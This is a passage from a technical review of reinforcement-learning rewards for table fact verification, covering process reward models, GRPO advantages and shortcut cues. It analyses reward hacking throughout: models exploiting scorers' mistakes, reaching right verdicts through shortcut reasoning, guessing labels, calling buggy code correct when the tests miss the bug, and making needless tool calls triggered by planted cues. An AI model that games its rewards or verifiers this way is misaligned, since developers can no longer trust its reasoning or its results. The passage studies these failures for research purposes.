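Rewarding evidence had larger effects in other experiments. In *InterTab* (2026), removing the reward for locating cells lowered average accuracy by 2.87 points and INFOTABS accuracy by 4.87, but slightly raised accuracy on a dataset of simple, compact tables. The earlier *Reasoning-Table* (2025) used a stricter overlap score than MERIT's, dividing the number of correctly cited cells by the number of cells that were cited or needed. A response that cites one right cell and one wrong cell when two are needed scores 1/3 by this measure and 1/2 by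 MERIT's.

In *EviDARL* (2026), one stage gathers evidence from several tables, a second uses it to answer the question, and reinforcement learning trains them in turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of exactly right answers from 52.6% to 63.2% on one benchmark. On the questions that needed three tables, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.9% even though the measured sufficiency of the evidence fell slightly, from 58.9% to 57.6%.

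### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a written solution. Developers can use the scores as rewards in training or to choose among several solutions. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (Tang, Zhou and Mesgar, 2025) tested choosing among solutions on tables. Its main scorer analyses a step in words, writes and runs Python code to check it, and outputs "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability of "Yes", and the method selects the solution with the highest average score.

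The training labels for steps came largely from final answers. From each point in a solution, a model wrote several continuations, and v is the share that reached the right answer. The progress made by step i is then

progress = v(after step i) / v(after step i − 1)

With true-or-false answers, this method can reward a bad step. Suppose a solution about Norman and Mayfair uses their wins instead of their ranks. Continuations from that step will produce 3 and 2 and correctly refute the statement, so the mistake is scored as progress. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues had a second model, QwQ-32B, judge the same steps and discarded cases where the two methods disagreed. The procedure replaces human labelling with a great deal of computation.

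Running code made the scorer much better at judging steps. On hand-marked TabFact solutions, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy was 90.1% with code and 80.3% without. Final answers improved less. This table shows accuracy when a method picks one of eight solutions. The scorers had not trained on SciTab, which contains claims from scientific papers.

| Method | TabFact | SciTab |
|---|---|---|
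| A single solution | 85.2% | 57.1% |
| Most common answer | 88.5% | 62.6% |
| Small scorer, words only | 88.4% | 60.1% |
| Small scorer, with code | 90.2% | 60.6% |
| Large scorer, with code | 92.4% | 63.8% |
| Always picking a right answer if there is one | 97.7% | 88.4% |

On SciTab, the small scorer did worse than simply taking the most common answer.

A high average step score is also weak evidence that the answer is right. One solution correctly counted the drivers in racing teams in its first seven steps, then listed five qualifying teams in the eighth but gave the answer as four. Even if every step were scored correctly, the solution would average 7/8. Giving the last steps more weight raised the large scorer's accuracy by 1.1 points on TabFact and 2.7 on SciTab.

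Tang and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a solution that misread two opinion polls but still picked the right one, and they consider its low score too harsh. They are right if the score is used to choose answers, but a developer trying to detect a shortcut would want a low score.

Scorers can also rely on surface cues. In *TaTToo*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) took 500 solutions and, in each one, replaced the retrieved part of the table with a random part. A leading 72-billion-weight scorer built for mathematics gave almost the same scores to both versions. Its scores may have depended on whether a step looked well formed, in which case a solution that quoted Lee Janzen's row for a claim about Mayfair could pass.

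Zou and colleagues trained a table scorer on more than 60,000 examples with step labels, mostly from language models, with people helping to filter the solutions. In the reinforcement learning stage, its reward for judging a step was

s = match + λ₁ · log p(correct label) + λ₂ · support

Here "match" is 1 if the scorer's judgement agrees with the label, p is the probability it gives to that label, and "support" is 1 if its explanation correctly uses the output of a tool, such as a table lookup. On a fact-checking test with 32 candidate solutions, choosing by the scorer's scores gave 82.0% accuracy. Without the support term, accuracy was 76.3%, slightly below the 77.4% from taking the most common answer. The gain shows that looking things up helps, but it doesn't directly test whether the new scorer detects a random piece of table.

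*VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned scorers can be biased and that a model in training can exploit their mistakes. A fixed formula avoids learned bias but can itself reward a surface cue. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) scores intermediate tables by the words they share with the question, so a correct step can receive no reward if its table shares none. For the sentence about Norman and Mayfair, a table containing only "Equal: False" would receive no reward, although it holds the result of the right comparison. Adding this reward at each step, rather than using it only to rank finished solutions, changed accuracy by between −4.0 and +2.5 points across five combinations of model and dataset.

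## Language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards

Scoring every reasoning step requires a reliable scorer, so developers often reward a language model only for its final verdict. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. This is an example of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes as training on tasks that a program can grade. Training still changes the reasoning, even though it isn't graded, because rewarding a verdict makes all the words that led up to it more likely.

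### Eight attempts at one statement

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same input, and each response gets an "advantage", which measures its reward against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the words in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

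Suppose a model writes eight responses to a "tie" statement about the golf table. In four, it looks up and compares the two cells. In the other four, it states that ties are rare and refutes the statement.

| Statement | Reward for comparing | Reward for "ties are rare" | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Mayfair tie in rank (false) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
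| Norman and Janzen tie in wins (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |

(In the first row the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero.)

The false statement teaches the model nothing because all eight responses earn the same reward. Only true ties lower the shortcut's reward. If 20% of "tie" statements are true, comparing has an average advantage of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 over the shortcut, and if none are true, it has no advantage. Ordinary training on labels is worse in one respect, because each false tie strengthens the link between the word "tie" and "refuted", whereas here a false tie doesn't change the model as long as all eight verdicts are right.

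The size of the advantage also depends on how many responses compare cells. If only one of the eight does, it gets +2.65 on a true tie and the other seven get −0.38 each. If none do, all eight are wrong and the advantage is zero again. If a model compares cells in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups would contain a comparison, so most true ties would give no training signal.

### When the comparison is unreliable

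A weak model will sometimes read the wrong cell. Suppose that one of the four comparisons in each group gives the wrong verdict. On a false tie, that response gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the comparing responses average −0.38 and the shortcut responses +0.38. On a true tie, the averages are +0.77 and −0.77. With 20% true ties, the average advantage of comparing is

0.2 × 0.77 − 0.8 × 0.38 = −0.15

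Training now favours the shortcut, which is right 80% of the time, over the comparison, which is right 75% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation favours the shortcut slightly more. If 27% of the ties were true, comparing would be right slightly more often than the shortcut (75% against 73%), but its average advantage would still be about −0.07, because a lone failure in a successful group counts very heavily.

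A model must do a multi-step comparison quite accurately before the comparison earns more reward than following the cue. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes a proof in which a model chooses between two options at each of d steps, and a chain with any wrong step still earns the reward half the time. If the model chooses at random, getting one particular step right rather than wrong multiplies its chance of a reward by 1 + 1/2^(d−1). This raises the chance from 50% to 53.1% for the five steps that a "tie" statement takes, but only to 50.1% for ten steps. The benefit grows as the model improves at the other steps, so learning some steps can make the rest easier to learn.

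But the shortcut of refuting every tie already scores 80%. If a failed comparison still gives the right answer half the time, the whole chain of steps must succeed more than 60% of the time for comparing to score higher. With five equally reliable steps, each must be right about 90% of the time. This may be one reason that training a model on written demonstrations first helps so much.

*Honesty Is a Race* describes a similar contest between behaviours in a programming task, where a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, and it earns a reward only if the counterexample works. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. In these experiments, two rewards with the same expected value at the start of training could lead to opposite outcomes, so the initial averages don't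 determine which behaviour the model learns. The parallel is imperfect because the "tie" shortcut reaches a right verdict for a bad reason, while answering "correct" for a buggy program is a wrong verdict that the tests fail to catch.

### Right verdicts from flawed reasoning

Whether the reward is wrong in the "tie" case depends on its purpose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, counts a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. By that standard, if 80% of ties are false, a reward for the verdict has an 80% false-positive rate on responses that refute every tie.

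Researchers disagree about whether rewarding only the answer still favours sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) claims that it does. In its experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model checked each chain of reasoning three times. If each check passed a flawed chain 20% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would pass it 0.8% of the time. The actual rate would probably be higher, because a model that reads the same text three times tends to repeat some of its mistakes.

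The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the opposite view. In one of the paper's tests, a second model reads the question and the reasoning and predicts the answer. This catches reasoning that doesn't lead to the verdict, but it would not catch the shortcut, because anyone who reads "ties are rare, so the statement is probably false" can predict "refuted".

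Both sides could be right about different tasks, because the number of possible answers strongly affects what share of right answers come from proper reasoning. Suppose half of a model's responses reason properly and are always right. If the other half pick one of the golf table's 30 cells at random, about 97% of the right answers come from proper reasoning. That share falls to 67% if they guess between two labels, and to 56% if they follow a cue that is right 80% of the time.

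In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a document supports a claim and to set out its evidence and reasoning in a fixed format. When they rewarded only the correct choice between two labels and used groups of eight responses, the model made no progress in 350 steps. They attribute this to groups in which nearly every response earned zero, but their figures only partly support that explanation. At their reported initial success rate of about 37%, eight independent responses would all earn the same reward only 2.5% of the time. Either responses to the same claim tended to succeed or fail together, or something else prevented progress.

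Their remedy gives most of the reward to the evidence and the reasoning:

| Response | New reward | Label-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, good reasoning | about 1.13 | 1 |
| Wrong label, good reasoning | about 0.63 | 0 |
| Right label, poor reasoning | about 0.28 | 1 |
| Unreadable output | 0 | 0 |

They argue that the label-only reward "effectively pays for lucky guesses". The new reward breaks the false tie in the eight-attempt example. Each of the four comparisons scores 1.13 and each of the four shortcuts 0.28, so their advantages are +1 and −1 even though all eight verdicts are right. This works only if the scorer can recognise poor reasoning. Rewards for cells and calculations, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, have the same weakness. The new reward raised the F1 score from 64.9% to 69.0%. MiniCheck-7B, a larger verifier that outputs only a label and was trained on far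 more data, scored 81.2%.

### Training on tables

Two 2025 projects applied right-or-wrong rewards to TabFact, with 16 responses per statement and a small extra reward for following the output format. *Reasoning-Table* compares several ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | TabFact | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| Labels only | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Reasoning written by larger models | 90.2% | 79.5% |
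| Rewards only | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Written reasoning, then rewards | 92.8% | 85.7% |

In *Reasoning-Table*, training with rewards beat training on labels by about three points on TabFact. On FEVEROUS, training on labels alone did best, and training to imitate larger models' reasoning did clearly worse. The label-trained model may have learned cues in the statements, but the paper does not include a statement-only test to check this.

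Other results suggest that models trained with rewards do carry over better to new data. After training on answers alone for seven table-question datasets, the model's accuracy on a new dataset about airlines fell from 86.2% to 61.9%. Training with rewards raised it to 89.3%. Shuffling the rows and columns of Wikipedia tables cost the reward-trained model 6 points, compared with 11 for the one trained on answers alone. (The untrained model lost 10, and the order of rows matters to some questions, so not all of this is a shortcut.)

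*Reasoning-Table* also tested which examples to train on. A larger model answered each training example eight times, and dropping the examples it always got right gave the best results on questions and database queries. Such a filter could help with the "tie" shortcut. If the larger model relied on the word as a sign that a statement was false, the filter would remove false statements containing "tie" and keep true ones. But another version also dropped examples that the larger model always got wrong, which would remove the true statements too.

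The second project, *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained on 20,740 TabFact statements and three sets of table questions. If TabFact resembled the invented example, about 207 of those statements would contain "tie", and about 41 of the 207 would be true. Only those 41 would train the model against the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on TabFact.

| Starting model | Before | Rewards, all tasks | Rewards, short-answer questions only | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 |
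|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 72.2% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 74.1% | 87.6% | 83.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general pre-training only | 21.2% | 50.3% | – | – |

(The same Qwen model scored 82.8% in the other project before training, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

The fourth column is the most informative about cues. It covers models that were rewarded only for short answers to questions, which are hard to guess. These models still gained most of what the full training gave. They never saw a TabFact label in this training, so their gain did not come from linking a word to TabFact's labels. Leaving TabFact out raised Qwen's accuracy on INFOTABS from 83.7% to 89.7% but made almost no difference for Llama.

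The model in the last row seems to have learned to guess. The pre-trained Llama began at 21.2%, far below chance, so it presumably often failed to give a usable verdict. Training raised its accuracy to 50.3% on TabFact, and it also scored about 50% on INFOTABS and FEVEROUS. Yet its accuracy on Wikipedia table questions, where guesses are rarely correct, rose from 35.0% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the unstable training to the model's weak grasp of instructions. The two-label reward probably made the problem worse, since any valid verdict earns it half the time. Chen and colleagues got a similar result in 2019, when a program generator trained with the same kind of reward scored 54.1%.

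Yang and colleagues show responses from different stages of training for the models that did learn. The responses change from superficial answers to reasoning that names columns and does arithmetic. They chose these examples themselves and did not count how many correct verdicts were based on flawed reasoning.

Two other papers from 2025 share the name. In one, *Table-r1*, Jin, Xin and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code and reached 85.3% on TabFact. Training hardly changed how often at least one of 16 attempts was right on TabFact, because random sampling so often hits the right label. Sixteen random guesses between two labels would include the right one 99.998% of the time. Their reward penalises very short programs, which discourages code that only prints a verdict.

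Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Table-R1*, reward the model for naming the right rows and columns as well as for the answer. They subtract a penalty when a response is above average on one and below average on the other, because its reasoning "might be accidental". They did not test it on TabFact, and the penalty would not apply to a false tie that every response gets right, since no response would be above or below average on the answer. Responses that name the right rows and columns would still earn more reward.

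### The highest TabFact scores

Developers can also improve a model's verdicts without changing its weights. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* tested three programs that rewrite a model's instructions and use 100 labelled examples to choose the best version. With written reasoning, the best program raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on TabFact's harder statements by 2.4 points, to 86.9%. When the model gave only a verdict, the best result was 67.6%, so better instructions were far from enough to make up for the missing reasoning.

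One of these programs compares successful and failed attempts and adds explicit rules to the instructions. It selects the rules by accuracy, so it could keep "ties are rare" if that rule helped on those 100 examples. But a developer could read the rule and delete it, which is impossible when it is spread across a network's weights.

Pan and colleagues reached the highest score in these papers, 96.7%, in June 2026. They used GPT-5-mini with a variant of CRAFT, their method of reasoning from both a statement and its reversal. The main version of CRAFT scored 96.2%. Gao, Chen and Sun (2025) reached 93.4% with GPT-4o by retrieving written advice based on the model's mistakes, in *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding*. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the strongest current models can probably do better.

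CRAFT's second line of reasoning improved results with Llama 3.3 70B: reasoning from the original statement scored 92.1%, reasoning from the reversal scored 91.9%, and combining them scored 94.1%. But it may not catch a bias against ties. For "Greg Norman and Lee Janzen tie in wins", the reversal might be that they have different numbers of wins. A model with this bias would refute the original and accept the reversal. Those verdicts are consistent, so CRAFT would return the wrong answer without further checks. It could catch the error if the model refuted both statements, because those verdicts would conflict.

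A score of 96.7% rules out heavy reliance on wording, because BERT did no better than chance from the wording alone. But like the statement-only baseline, the score may not reveal reliance on a rare cue. If 1% of the 2,024 statements in Gao, Chen and Sun's test set contained "tie" and a fifth of those were true, a model that got all the true ones wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points.

### Cues in language models

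In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on entailment. The models tended to call a statement entailed if it matched something in their training text, whether or not the evidence supported it. Their judgements also depended partly on how common the statement's verb phrase was compared with the one in the evidence. Wang and Liu's altered football database suggests that memory still interferes with some 2026 models' answers, at least when a question requires combining several cells. Neither test isolates the effect of a single word like "tie".

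Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 58.0% when it gave only a verdict and 77.6% when it also wrote out its reasoning. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of cues either, because writing out the steps may have made the model rely less on cues or may only have helped it find cells and do sums. Running the crossed test with and without written reasoning would separate these explanations. If reasoning weakens the cue, errors on true ties should fall more for statements worded with "tie" than for those worded with "have the same number of wins".

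### Planted cues and needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted cues in a training set and then trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with right-or-wrong rewards. The model could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the questions of one type. They then tested the model on new mathematics problems with and without the cue.

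The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the share of searches on two sets of mathematics problems when it had appeared with the factual questions in training.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A line naming a web index as the source | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| A request to put the answer in tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| A header from a Python notebook | +3.5 | +0.5 |
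| The tag "CODE" | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The model learned the cues that suggest searching but mostly didn't learn those that suggest programming. When the programming cues accompanied the mathematics problems instead, the model didn't develop a matching habit of running needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that during training the model improved from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but barely improved at mathematics. They suggest that the model links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. This explanation fits their results, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and they trained each version only once.

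They also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue appeared with factual questions. At 80%, the rate assumed for "tie" throughout, the cue added 11.7 points of needless searches on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K. At 70%, it added none. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold means little, but the cue clearly didn't have to be perfectly reliable to cause needless searches.

The eight-attempt example helps to explain why the habit persists. A needless search that leaves the answer right doesn't lower the reward, so responses that include a search get the same advantage as those without one. Yang and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary call. The cue's effect then fell to 0.3 points or less.

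A model that checks tables by running queries could learn the opposite habit and skip the query whenever a statement contains "tie". When the statement falsely claims a tie, the model gets the same reward for skipping the query as for running it. A penalty for unnecessary calls would not correct this, because the model is leaving out a call it needs. The reward would have to penalise giving a verdict without looking up the two cells.
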